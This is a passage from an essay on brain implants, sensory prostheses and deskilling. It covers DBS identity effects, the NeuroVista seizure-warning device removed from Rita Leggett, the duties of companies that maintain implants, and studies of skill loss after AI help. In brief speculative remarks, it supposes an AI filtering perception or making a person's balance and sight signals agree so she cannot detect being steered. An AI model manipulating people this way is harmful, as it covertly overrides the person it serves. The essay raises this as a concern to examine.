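After some early operations for Parkinson's disease, patients said they felt estranged from themselves. Leentjens and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Michael Schüpbach and others, "a distressed mind in a repaired body?", in which patients also described a changed sense of their bodies. Ethicists have written a great deal about patients whose families no longer recognised them as the same person.

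The philosopher Frederic Gilbert and his colleagues John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen think there is little evidence that deep brain stimulation (DBS) changes personality. In *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* (2018), they reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found many theoretical discussions of changes to personality and identity, but very few studies with first-hand evidence of them. Ethicists often cited the same few cases, or each other. Striking cases are also more likely to be published than those in which a patient's tremor stopped and the patient otherwise felt the same.

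This is a good reason to doubt that such changes are common, but it doesn't rule them out. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen still consider patients' experiences an important ethical concern and want better studies. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders*, a more recent review, describes changes in personality or identity as unusual, and typically mild and temporary.

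Even a real change in personality may be welcome. Leentjens and colleagues note that divorce or the death of a partner also makes people revise their sense of who they are. They think it matters more whether a patient finds the change disruptive or liberating, especially since a disorder such as anorexia may have distorted her sense of herself before surgery. But this test relies on her feelings about the change, which the stimulation may affect. If she complains of feeling like a stranger, the device hasn't removed her ability to object. If she is delighted, she may be better, or she may be like Victor, the imaginary pianist whose implant left him indifferent to music.

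### What a visual prosthesis leaves out

Devices that restore sight have to select what to show. PRIMA, an implant for people who have lost central vision to a retinal disease, has 378 pixels, while a phone camera has millions. A camera on the user's glasses films the scene, and a small processor prepares the picture. The glasses project it in infrared light onto a chip two millimetres wide under the retina, and the chip turns the light into currents that stimulate the surviving cells. The user can zoom in and change the contrast.

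Frank Holz and colleagues reported the main trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2025. Surgeons gave the implant to 38 people, and 26 of the 32 tested a year later could read noticeably smaller letters. Nineteen participants had serious complications, most of them soon after surgery. The implant doesn't restore normal sight, but reading a label matters a lot to someone who couldn't do it before.

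PRIMA leaves much of the choice to the user, who points the camera and decides when to zoom, but other software would choose more for the user. In *Deep Learning-Based Scene Simplification for Bionic Vision* (2021), Nicole Han and colleagues showed sighted volunteers simulations of what an implant user might see. Some emphasised whatever was likely to catch the eye, some showed what was nearby, and others picked out objects such as people and cars. The last approach seemed to help viewers understand a scene best.

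With so few pixels, some choice of this kind is unavoidable and probably helpful. But if the software highlights doors and leaves out posters, a woman using it might walk past a poster for a concert she would have loved and never know about it. The filter would have kept her from wanting to go, without overruling any choice she had made. She can reduce this risk by turning the filter off, asking a friend what is there, or using any natural sight she has left, such as the side vision that PRIMA's users generally keep. Someone whose senses all passed through one system would have nothing to compare it with.

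### Steering people through their sense of balance

A false signal to the senses can also move someone's body. The balance organs in the inner ear detect turning and tilting. Researchers can stimulate the nerves from these organs by passing a weak current between electrodes behind the ears, a technique called galvanic vestibular stimulation. The person feels as if she is tipping towards the negative electrode and leans the other way to correct it. If she tries to walk straight while blindfolded, she veers towards the positive electrode, so an experimenter can steer her left or right by reversing the current.

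Mueller and colleagues list this among technologies whose effects range from a gentle prompt to movement that people can't easily resist. Unlike with electrical muscle stimulation, the walker's own nervous system contracts her muscles. She is trying to walk straight, and her movements would keep her straight if the signal were accurate. She could truthfully say that she moved her own legs, so asking her about that wouldn't reveal the problem.

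Vision greatly reduces the effect because she can see that she is drifting off course. That protection depends on her senses getting information from separate sources. An AI that controlled both her balance and her sight could remove it by making the two agree.

### Glasses that make good choices attractive

ari_rahikkala's Consequence Glasses, from the comments on the earring story, would change perception much more thoroughly than any of these devices, by making good choices look, sound or taste appealing.

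They are easy to defend when the wearer keeps the knob low. ari_rahikkala suggests that at 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, they would protect the wearer only against the tricks that work best on her. Her most tempting junk food would taste slightly stale, though not enough to make her less happy, and a video game's rewards would seem a little more arbitrary. At 1, the world would become rather abstract, because nearly everything she saw would represent its consequences.

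The commenter's best argument is that our natural perception already works something like these glasses. Evolution made sugar delicious because our ancestors needed energy, regardless of whether that would make us happy in a world full of cheap biscuits. If natural perception already pushes us towards some choices, why is it worse to be pushed towards better ones?

One answer is that the glasses hide the reasons. A warning that a man has cheated three business partners gives the wearer something she can check and remember. If he merely looks shabby, she avoids him without learning why, and she may find him charming again when she takes the glasses off. The glasses could also affect her judgement of the glasses. Suppose a setting of 0.3 would be good for her. At 0.2, the glasses might already make turning the knob up look appealing. She would choose each turn, but from the second onwards she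 would be looking through the glasses as she judged them.

ari_rahikkala saw this difficulty, worrying that the only way to decide whether to wear the glasses might be to put them on and look in a mirror. A simple precaution would be to take them off before touching the knob. This wouldn't make her judgement perfect, because she would still have her natural biases, but those biases at least wouldn't be tuned to sell her a pair of glasses.

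### Whose wishes count, with the device on or off?

Meier and D'Sa propose a similar precaution for DBS. They distinguish two effects that stimulation can have on decisions. It can move a patient above or below the legal standard for competence, as it did with the Dutch patient. It can also change which option a patient chooses while remaining legally competent.

Their example of the latter is Ruth, a fictional patient whose stimulator controls her Parkinson's symptoms but lowers her mood. She develops bowel cancer, and she understands the facts whether the stimulator is on or off. With it on, she prefers a simple operation that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place. With it off, she feels able to face a harder operation that might remove the cancer.

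If Ruth gave the same answer in both states, her doctors could be fairly confident that the stimulator hadn't determined it. When the answers differ, Meier and D'Sa describe five ways to proceed. Her doctors could follow the wish she expresses in her usual state, her latest wish, or her earliest one. They could write down her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other. Or they could change the treatments on offer, perhaps by adding more help during recovery, until she chose the same one in both states.

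Following the latest wish is roughly what doctors do now, but it can give strange results when the decision is about the device itself:

| Wish with the device on | Wish with the device off | Result if the latest wish counts |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | It stays on |
| Off | Off | It stays off |
| On | Off | It stays as it is |
| Off | On | It keeps switching |

The third row is the most worrying for someone linked to an AI. If she would want to keep the link whenever it was on and refuse it whenever it was off, whether she ended up with it would depend entirely on whether it was on to begin with. The pattern in the last row already occurs with drugs, which people sometimes stop taking when they feel well and ask for again when they don't.

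Following the wish Ruth has in her usual state makes some sense, because she will probably live with the consequences while the stimulator is on. But after twenty years with an AI, being linked would be a person's usual state, so this rule would favour the AI simply because it had been there so long. Following the person's earliest wish would avoid this, but would ignore everything they had learned since.

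Showing Ruth both sets of reasons seems best, although it takes a lot of the doctors' time. She still can't judge them neutrally, since she has to read them with the stimulator either on or off. People also tend to fit the effects of stimulation into a coherent story about their own reasoning, so she might sincerely explain her choice without mentioning her mood. A relative who knew her well might notice what she had missed.

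Doctors can recommend the comparison to a competent patient, but she may refuse it. The comparison is also riskier with a device that treats a psychiatric disorder, because turning the device off could cause her great distress or put her in danger. Her answer with it off might then come from severe depression, which is hardly a better guide to her values than the implant is.

### Instructions that bind a later self

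Someone who expects a device to change her wishes could give instructions before she gets it. In a Ulysses contract, a person asks others to carry out her decision even if she later objects. The name comes from Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast. While she is well, a woman with bipolar disorder might ask her doctors to admit her to hospital the next time she becomes manic, whatever she says then.

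The usual justification is that the contract protects her own values from a temporary illness. She may know from previous episodes that she will give away her savings and be horrified a month later. If she has thought about this and chosen what should happen, overriding her during an episode is different from overriding someone who never agreed to it. Following the contract reduces her control for a few weeks but can increase her control over her life as a whole.

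A person linking to an AI for the first time would lack much of this support. She would have no previous episodes to learn from, and the change might last for the rest of her life. If doctors overruled her and left the device on, her gratitude afterwards would not be reliable evidence that they were right, because the device might have caused it.

The law is another obstacle. Meier and D'Sa note that an earlier competent decision can't bind a patient who is competent now. A contract could therefore govern the Dutch patient while he was manic, but not Ruth, and probably not Victor. Such a contract couldn't control a device that changed what people wanted without damaging their ability to reason.

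Some philosophers would give the earlier self more authority. Ronald Dworkin, in *Life's Dominion* (1993), discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy with her simple life. Suppose that, before her illness, she had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia. Dworkin thought others should respect it, because she had signed it when she could still judge what she wanted for her life as a whole. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that Margo now enjoys her life, and that doctors should protect her current interests rather than those of her earlier self, who can no longer be disappointed.

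Dresser's objection is even stronger when the later self can reason. Suppose a woman with severe depression fears that an implant will make her shallow, so she agrees to it on condition that her doctors turn it off permanently after a year, even if she begs them not to. By the end of the year she has gone back to work, made up with her sister and learned that no other treatment is likely to help. She asks to keep the implant. She has excellent reasons, none of which she knew when she signed, and enforcing the contract could make her suicidal again.

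But if the implant had made her shallow, she might also beg to keep it and say that her life was going well. Odysseus's sailors had a similar problem. The wax that kept them from hearing the Sirens would also have kept them from hearing Odysseus if he had warned them of a rock ahead.

She would do better to commit to a procedure than to an outcome. Her contract could require the doctors to turn the implant down for a day, if that was safe, show her what she had written before the operation, and ask her again with her sister in the room. They would then follow her new answer. This lets her change her mind for a good reason but reduces the risk that the implant is causing the change. The procedure works only while she can still think and speak for herself with the implant turned down, so someone linked to an AI for life would need to repeat it regularly, starting long before it seemed necessary.

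## What happens when an implant is removed or loses support

Someone who compares her life with an implant on and off, and decides to keep it, can still lose it if the company behind it runs out of money. This happened to Rita Leggett, an Australian woman who in 2010 began testing a device that warned her of epileptic seizures. Losing it hurt her for years, even though it only gave warnings and never moved her body or altered her mood. Her device therefore resembles the start of the scenario much more than the end.

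### A light that predicted seizures

Leggett had a seizure about once a week, and no drug had stopped them. One made her fall down some stairs and break her jaw so badly that surgeons rebuilt it with a piece of her rib. She never knew when the next would come, so she couldn't drive or swim, according to a New Yorker article, *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*

A Seattle company called NeuroVista wanted to warn people like her when a seizure was likely. *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy* (DiLorenzo, Leyde and Kaplan, 2019) describes its device. Surgeons laid 16 electrodes on the surface of the brain and ran wires under the skin to a unit in the chest, which sent the recordings by radio to a handheld box. Engineers could extract 288 features from these recordings, such as the average strength of the signal at one electrode. After a patient had at least five seizures,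 the engineers chose the 16 features that best predicted that patient's seizures. The box then showed a red light when a seizure was likely, a blue one when it was unlikely, and a white one in between.

The engineers compared each patient's red light with a random warning that was on for the same share of the time, because a light that was red all day would catch every seizure but be useless. The red light had to do better than the random warning and catch more than 65 percent of seizures.

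Cook, O'Brien and colleagues (2013), in *Prediction of seizure likelihood with a long-term, implanted seizure advisory system*, report that the device passed in 11 of the 15 people who received it. In two of them, it predicted every seizure during the first four months of warnings, although each had only three seizures. The warnings came an average of 114 minutes before a seizure, long enough for a tablet to work, but ranged from 5 minutes to 16 hours.

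The trial did not show that warnings improved people's lives. Cook and colleagues found no significant change in anxiety, depression, seizure severity or quality of life after four months, but with so few patients, they could have detected only a large change. The averages also hid differences between patients, since one person's life improved greatly and another's got worse.

### How Leggett came to rely on the device

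Leggett's first warning came at the hairdresser's, and she had time to go home and get into bed. Later she took anti-seizure medicine whenever the red light came on, and she stopped having seizures.

The light left every decision to her, but it influenced many of them. In Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), *Embodiment and Estrangement*, a participant who is evidently Leggett says that she could bake and shower safely, and make decisions without worrying about what might happen. She also says that nothing could stop her, which Gilbert and colleagues treat as a possible sign that she overestimated her abilities. She married a man she met through online dating. On her wedding day she put the box aside because it didn't go with her dress, so she could still choose to go without it for a while.

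"We were calibrated together," she told the New Yorker. "We became one." They were close to literally calibrated together, because the engineers fitted the device to her brain while she learned to act on its warnings. Her feeling that they became one is easier to understand given her epilepsy. Since childhood, seizures had made her lose awareness without warning, and she felt that each one erased some of her memories. With the device, she could count on staying aware for the rest of the afternoon.

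Some philosophers take her words more literally. Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, discuss her case under the name "patient R". According to *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026), they argue that the device belonged to her mind because it was permanently connected to her, and she trusted and depended on it. Clark and Chalmers gave much the same reasons for including Otto's notebook in his mind. But Otto can keep his notebook working without help, while many NeuroVista patients needed engineers to retrain their algorithm about every four months. If the device was part of Leggett's mind, a company in Seattle probably had to maintain that part regularly.

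### Why the device came out

NeuroVista spent $70 million and then couldn't find more investors. The Star-Telegram reports that investors were uneasy about a product that required opening the skull, and that the implant's battery lasted only three years. Once the company closed, nobody would be there to help if the battery ran out or a wire broke. In 2013 Leggett's neurologist told her that the device had to come out. Her husband asked whether he could do anything to prevent it, and she later said she would have done anything to keep it.

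In *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023) draw on interviews over six years to describe a woman whose implant was removed. They report that she became more able to act while she had the implant and suffered lasting trauma after losing it. They say the removal "robbed" her of abilities the device had given her and may have infringed her rights. As far as they know, hers is the first reported case of this kind.

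She wept when the New Yorker's reporter asked about the device in 2020, though by then she was free of seizures without it. When she gets a "flip-floppy" feeling, she takes a tablet, sometimes after asking her husband what he thinks. Before the implant, the confusion that followed her frequent seizures made such signs hard to notice. She said that losing the device was terrible, that she had gained something valuable from it, and that she would love another.

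Leggett could therefore manage without the device, which is one of the things withdrawal requires, but she had never wanted to stop using it. Her case is good evidence that people can grieve for a device that only advised them, but it does little to show that they become helpless without one.

### Other people with the same device

Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six of the 15 participants for the 2017 paper. Four felt more confident or more in control, and one of these four said the device hadn't changed him as a person. Only one participant, who appears to be Leggett, described merging with it. Another participant ignored the warnings and "just kept on doing my own thing".

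The sixth participant hated the device. She is probably Hannah Galvin, whom the New Yorker interviewed, because their accounts closely match. Galvin had wanted to be a dancer and had spent years treating her seizures as brief interruptions that she didn't need to know about. She joined the trial at twenty-two. Her light flashed constantly because she was having up to a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about. She felt as if someone else were inside her head and became depressed. When surgeons removed the device, she was enormously relieved.

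Both women's devices were accurate. Leggett's occasional warnings were useful because she could take a tablet and get on with her day. Galvin's warning light came on too often for her to do the same, as many as a hundred times a day, so it mostly reminded her that she was ill. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that doctors might decline to give such implants to people who already struggle with how their illness affects their self-image, at least until more is known.

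Six interviews are too few to show how common either reaction is. Gilbert told the New Yorker that he sometimes stops hearing from patients in early trials whose results were poor, so interviews may leave out the unhappiest people. But Leggett isn't the only person to have felt joined to an implant. *The Psychological Impacts of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces on Human Agency and Autonomy* (Gilbert, 2025) reports a strong sense of integration in a paralysed long-term user. Zhao and Lin also quote a user called Nicole, who on about her second day of training stopped talking about moving the robotic arm and began to say "I moved my arm."

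### Wanting to keep a device and losing it

People can lose support for commercial implants as well as experimental ones. The Argus II, made by the Californian company Second Sight, gave some blind people a crude form of sight. A camera on a pair of glasses sent signals to 60 electrodes on the retina, and users learned to interpret the flashes of light they saw. In 2022, Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in IEEE Spectrum that Second Sight had stopped making the device in 2019 and had nearly gone out of business the following year. More than 350 people had its implants in their eyes. They could keep the implants, but one broken wire could permanently end their artificial vision. A failed implant could also interfere with an MRI scan, and removing it could be painful or expensive.

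A device can also stop being useful while its makers are still there to help. Xing and colleagues describe a woman in Utrecht who used a brain implant at home for almost seven years. For more than three of those years, it was the only way she could start a conversation. She began to use it less after about the sixth year. She stopped after seven and a half, when she could no longer control it reliably, although her doctors and engineers found no technical fault.

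Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first recipient, was luckier. Within weeks of his operation in 2024, several of the implant's threads came out of his brain and he lost control of his cursor. Neuralink restored it by changing the software that interprets his brain signals. The company could do this only because it still employed people who understood that software.

In 2026, another company, Synchron, paused trials of its second-generation implant because the device performed poorly in the first volunteers, according to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026), which cites Wired. Synchron blamed a cable that carries signals from the implant to the electronics, and said it had found no safety problem. These volunteers may not have had time to depend on the device, so this is a weaker example than the woman in Utrecht. But it shows that even a company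 recently valued at almost $1 billion can implant a device in people before it works properly.

### Wanting to stop when removal is dangerous

Removing an implant may require a risky operation. Scar tissue can bind a device to the brain if it has been in the body for a long time. The review *Multifunctional material platforms for neural interfaces* warns that pulling electrodes out can then tear nerve tissue or cause bleeding inside the skull, and that the industry has no agreed procedure for removing them. The danger varies with the design. Surgeons have removed arrays that penetrate the brain after as long as 2,130 days (nearly six years). Implants placed in a vein raise different questions, because in sheep the lining of the vein grew over the device. Xing and colleagues note that the main human trial of such a device followed only four people for a year, too few and too briefly to show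 whether surgeons could remove it later.

A person who can't safely have an implant removed may still be able to switch it off. For Galvin, a dead battery in the box would have stopped the flashing, even with the electrodes still on her brain. She would still have had some of the risks, such as infection, and the "antenna" in her chest that she hated. Switching off is therefore an imperfect way to withdraw, but it lets a person stop the machine without the danger of surgery. In the scenario, a person whose implant couldn't be removed could still stop the AI if the power switch worked without relying on the AI.

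That wouldn't help someone who needed what the implant did. The Dutch man with Parkinson's disease could have his stimulation turned off at any time, but then he couldn't leave his bed.

### Being able to stop at a high cost

Most people who want to stop using an implant can probably do so without being left paralysed, but they may need surgery and time to recover, and then have to relearn how to manage with whatever they used before. Gilbert warns that early volunteers face a further risk, because an experimental implant can have irreversible effects that later prevent them from receiving the better treatment they helped to develop.

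The social harm can be hard to see from outside. When a journalist asked Galvin about joining the trial, she said her life was fine. "I was too young to tell the truth," she said later. She complained to NeuroVista about the device but didn't feel anyone took her seriously. Мінфін's *«Взула і забула»* (2026) reports similar concerns from the BCI Pioneers Coalition, a group of people who have taken part in implant trials. They say volunteers may feel pressured because they want to help the research or fear losing the technology. The coalition also wants to limit confidentiality agreements so that they can't stop participants from talking to a doctor, lawyer or regulator.

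### Who can decide on removal

A competent adult can generally refuse an operation, even one she agreed to earlier. Zhao and Lin apply this to implants. A volunteer can validly agree at the start of a trial to have her device removed at the end, but she can't yet know what living with it will be like. They argue that if she still has the capacity to decide, her later, better-informed wish should normally outweigh the form she signed.

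Doctors can override a refusal by finding the patient incompetent. In 2013 a woman told Gilbert that she had become suicidal after receiving deep brain stimulation in a depression trial. Her doctors wanted to remove the implant, but she wanted to keep it because she thought it hadn't had a proper chance to work. They told her she wasn't competent to decide. Gilbert found her long emails coherent and thought that removal was arguably a violation of her human rights. But he had heard only her side, and a person can write coherently while a device is endangering her life.

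The right to refuse surgery would have let Leggett keep her electrodes, but they would soon have had no battery, and nobody would have been retraining the algorithm. To keep what she valued, she needed somebody to have a duty to maintain the device.

### Who has to maintain an implant

Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, people can withdraw from a study at any time without reprisal. Its 2024 version also requires sponsors and researchers to plan before a trial for participants who will still need a treatment afterwards, if the trial finds it beneficial and reasonably safe, though an ethics committee can approve exceptions. Leggett benefited from her device, but a sponsor in NeuroVista's position might argue that this requirement didn't cover it, because the trial found no significant improvement in the patients' lives on average.

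The code is also not itself a law, and a bankrupt company can't carry out its promises. Cassinadri and Ienca find a regulatory gap in what sponsors and investigators owe people with implants after a trial ends. Xing and colleagues similarly conclude that existing work gives reasons to discuss support, removal and costs in advance, but doesn't establish a universal legal rule. They add that researchers often don't record what happened to people after they stopped using an implant, so it is hard to tell how many have been left in Leggett's position.

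China has written several sets of ethical guidelines for this research since 2024. According to Zhao and Lin, the guidelines require researchers to explain the risks and let people withdraw, but don't cover what should happen if someone no longer wants her implant removed. Hubei province has set a price of 3,139 yuan for removing one. Zhao and Lin worry that removal could become the default because it has a standard price, while there is no equivalent arrangement for keeping a device.

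In November 2025, UNESCO adopted the first global recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. Its principles include protecting mental integrity (broadly, freedom from unwanted changes to one's mind) and cognitive liberty (broadly, freedom to make decisions about one's own brain activity). The recommendation doesn't bind governments as a treaty would. Its principles would also be easier to apply to a surgeon who removed an implant by force than to investors who declined to put more money into a company. Some legal scholars doubt that new rights are needed, since existing rights to privacy, bodily integrity and freedom of thought may cover the main threats.

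### What could be arranged beforehand

Zhao and Lin propose that researchers ask participants about removal again after they have lived with the implant, and that ethics committees continue to review their cases. They also propose separating the decision to leave a study from the decision to give up the device, which they argue people now tend to treat as one. A participant tired of tests and questionnaires could then leave the research, keep her implant and continue to receive support.

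The BCI Pioneers Coalition asks for more practical arrangements in non-binding recommendations, published in 2026, that six of its members helped write. It wants every trial to settle in advance who will maintain the implant, who will pay, and what will happen if the study ends early. Participants should have plenty of warning before a removal, and a reserve fund should pay for the operation if they need it. If the device is helping someone, researchers should consider letting them keep using it.

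A fund for removals is much easier to set up than one for continued use, because each person normally needs the operation only once. Suppose it costs $500,000 a year to employ engineers and nurses for ten users. Twenty years of support would cost $10 million, which the company would have to set aside before it knew whether the device worked. Few start-ups could afford this, and a strict rule requiring it might prevent some useful trials. A limited promise, such as five years of support and a year's notice, would at least give people time to prepare.

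*A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* asks whether manufacturers should keep their intellectual property rights over a device once it has become part of someone's body. If a failed company had to hand its software and designs to a hospital or university, another team might be able to retrain an algorithm like Leggett's, though it would still need money and spare parts.

Xing and colleagues propose that doctors record a tested fallback before implanting a device. For Leggett, this might have meant practising recognising her own warning signs while she still had the red light to check them against, instead of working them out alone after the implant was removed. That would be feasible for a device with one function. Someone whose AI had made all her decisions would need a fallback for all of them. If that fallback was her own judgement, she would need to have kept using it while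 she had the AI.

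## Do abilities return after a machine has done the work?

Deskilling is the loss of an ability because a machine has been exercising it. It could take away the judgement a person plans to fall back on, even if her brain is uninjured. While the machine does the work, she practises less, pays less attention and makes fewer mistakes to learn from. Researchers have started to measure what people can do when the help stops, but they know much less about whether lost abilities return.

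### Taking over when the task is hardest

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in industrial plants. Engineers automate a plant because a computer controls it better than people do, then ask the operators to watch the computer and take over if it fails. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. After years of only watching, an experienced operator may be no better than a beginner. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

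Watching a machine work doesn't keep a person ready to take over. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The operator also lacks recent knowledge. People who ran plants by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone taking back control of her life from an AI after twenty years would need much longer. She might still be a good judge of people but not know what the AI had promised her sister, or why it had moved her savings. Good records could fill many of these gaps, so missing knowledge is probably easier to fix than a lost ability.

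Bainbridge's paper is an argument with little data, but aviation has since provided some. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night, with unreliable speed readings. They raised the nose until the plane stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The crash had several causes, and we can't tell from it how much skill the pilots had lost through lack of practice.

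In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much of the automation was working. The pilots could still control the plane by hand fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks the automation usually handled, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

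If this applies more widely, a person who had delegated everything might walk and cook well enough soon after she stopped delegating, but struggle to plan a week. But the pilots had an advantage over her, because airline pilots normally still take off by hand.

### Endoscopists on days without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the software arrived, it was on for some days and off for others, according to a random schedule.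 The researchers compared roughly three months on either side of the change:

| | Before the AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without the AI, the doctors' detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex.

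In the last column, the doctors found adenomas less often with the AI than they had before it arrived, even though it is supposed to help. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing doctors who used it with doctors whose unassisted performance it had already weakened. But the suspension of Poland's colonoscopy screening programme could also have lowered detection in the second period, whether the AI was on or off. It left the clinics free to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

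If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have searched less actively once they were used to software that pointed things out. They had an average of more than 27 years' experience and had probably not forgotten what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they had AI help. Doctors might recover from a habit of looking less much faster than from a loss of knowledge.

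A Norwegian trial gives this idea some support. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, this was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards, with no significant change. For less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' rate after using AI was no better than their rate before it.

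Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone, which would reconcile the two studies. However, they didn't test the doctors without AI during the months when the doctors were using it, so we can't tell whether the doctors had lost any skill. The AI also didn't improve the experienced doctors' results, so perhaps they had never relied on it much.

Another study, by Okumura and colleagues, found no decline in unassisted detection over three years, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that the study came from one hospital and that the research team included developers of the software. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinicians losing skills in only one study, the Polish one. Deskilling among experienced doctors is therefore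 plausible but far from established.

### People who learn with AI

The endoscopists had their skill before they began using AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes people like them from people still learning a skill, and the evidence of harm is stronger for learners. Bainbridge reported a similar worry in 1983, that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would never have that experience.

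In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a tutor built on the same model, which gave hints designed with teachers' help and avoided giving away the answer. A third group had no AI. During practice, the chatbot raised grades by 48 percent and the tutor by 127 percent. In an exam without AI, the students who had used the chatbot did 17 percent worse than those who had practised without AI. The tutor largely avoided this harm, but its benefit during practice didn't carry over into the exam.

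*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found something similar among working programmers. Fifty-two people had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used, and half of them had an AI assistant. On a 27-point quiz immediately afterwards, the AI group averaged 4.15 points lower, and they hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because the people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to supervise a machine, since finding errors is much of the job.

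Results varied greatly with how people used the AI. Four people had it write all the code and pasted it in. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39 percent. Seven asked it only about concepts, took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent. Another four kept asking it to find and fix their errors, took 31 minutes and scored 24 percent. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have preferred to ask about concepts.

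Even a few minutes of AI help can make people do worse once it is removed. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, asked people online to solve fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant that already had the answers, which the researchers removed without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, those who had used the AI solved 57 percent of these three problems, compared with 74 percent for those who had worked alone, and skipped nearly twice as many.

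That comparison was slightly unfair, because weak students in the AI group could copy their way through the early problems and stay in the study. Liu and colleagues fixed this in a second experiment, with 585 people after exclusions. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71 percent of the problems and the group without AI solving 77 percent, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. People who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65 percent, while those who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, almost the same as people without AI.

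People don't forget how to do fractions in fifteen minutes. The participants had missed some practice, and Liu and colleagues think they had also come to expect immediate answers. Losing the habit of persisting could matter a great deal when someone tries to stop relying on an AI. A woman might be able to do her own tax return but give up after ten minutes, because for years the AI had done such tasks as soon as she asked.

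### Help that outlasts the machine

Some help does leave people better off after it ends. In 2021, Kasahara, Takada and colleagues, in *Preserving Agency During Electrical Muscle Stimulation Training Speeds up Reaction Time*, tested whether people who had trained with EMS reacted faster once the electrodes came off. Seventeen people tapped as quickly as they could when a light came on. On different days they trained with a current that moved their finger at different times:

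| When the current moved the finger in training | Average gain afterwards, without EMS |
|---|---|
| Almost as soon as the light came on | 3.9 ms |
| 40 ms before the person would normally have tapped | 8.1 ms |
| After the person would normally have tapped | −0.9 ms |

Only the 8.1 ms gain was significantly different from zero. It came from the training that made people faster while leaving them some feeling that they had moved the finger themselves. Kasahara and colleagues conclude that this feeling is key to the benefit, but the difference between 8.1 and 3.9 ms wasn't statistically significant, so their results don't establish its importance. Motivation may also have mattered, since three people said they lost the will to try when the current was far too fast for them.

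The gain is also small, about 4 percent of a normal reaction time in the study, and the researchers measured it only shortly after training. They describe it as a kind of adaptation that lasts for minutes. They also cite earlier research in which three weeks of ordinary practice made people about 20 ms faster, an improvement that lasted another three weeks. Ordinary practice therefore has better evidence behind it than EMS.

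*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies. This is weak evidence, because the study looked back at the records of only six doctors, but it fits the improvement among Okumura's stronger endoscopists. In both cases the doctors still handled the camera and searched the bowel themselves. The earring's wearers did nothing comparable, because it told them what to do without giving reasons they could learn from.

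### How long relearning takes

None of these studies measured how long it takes to retrain people who have lost a skill to a machine. Such research appears to be rare. Liu and colleagues tested people on three problems after removing the AI, and Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz the same day. The Norwegian trial came closest by following doctors after they stopped using the AI, but it found no loss of skill to reverse.

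Older research on memory gives some reason for optimism. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and later timed how long he took to relearn them. After a month he had forgotten most of them, but relearning still took about a fifth less time than the first learning. He was his own only subject, and memorising syllables is very different from a decision like choosing a husband. Still, his results suggest that people can keep part of a skill they seem to have lost. Someone who linked to an AI at forty would probably relearn faster than someone who linked at twelve, because the younger person would be learning many things for the first time.

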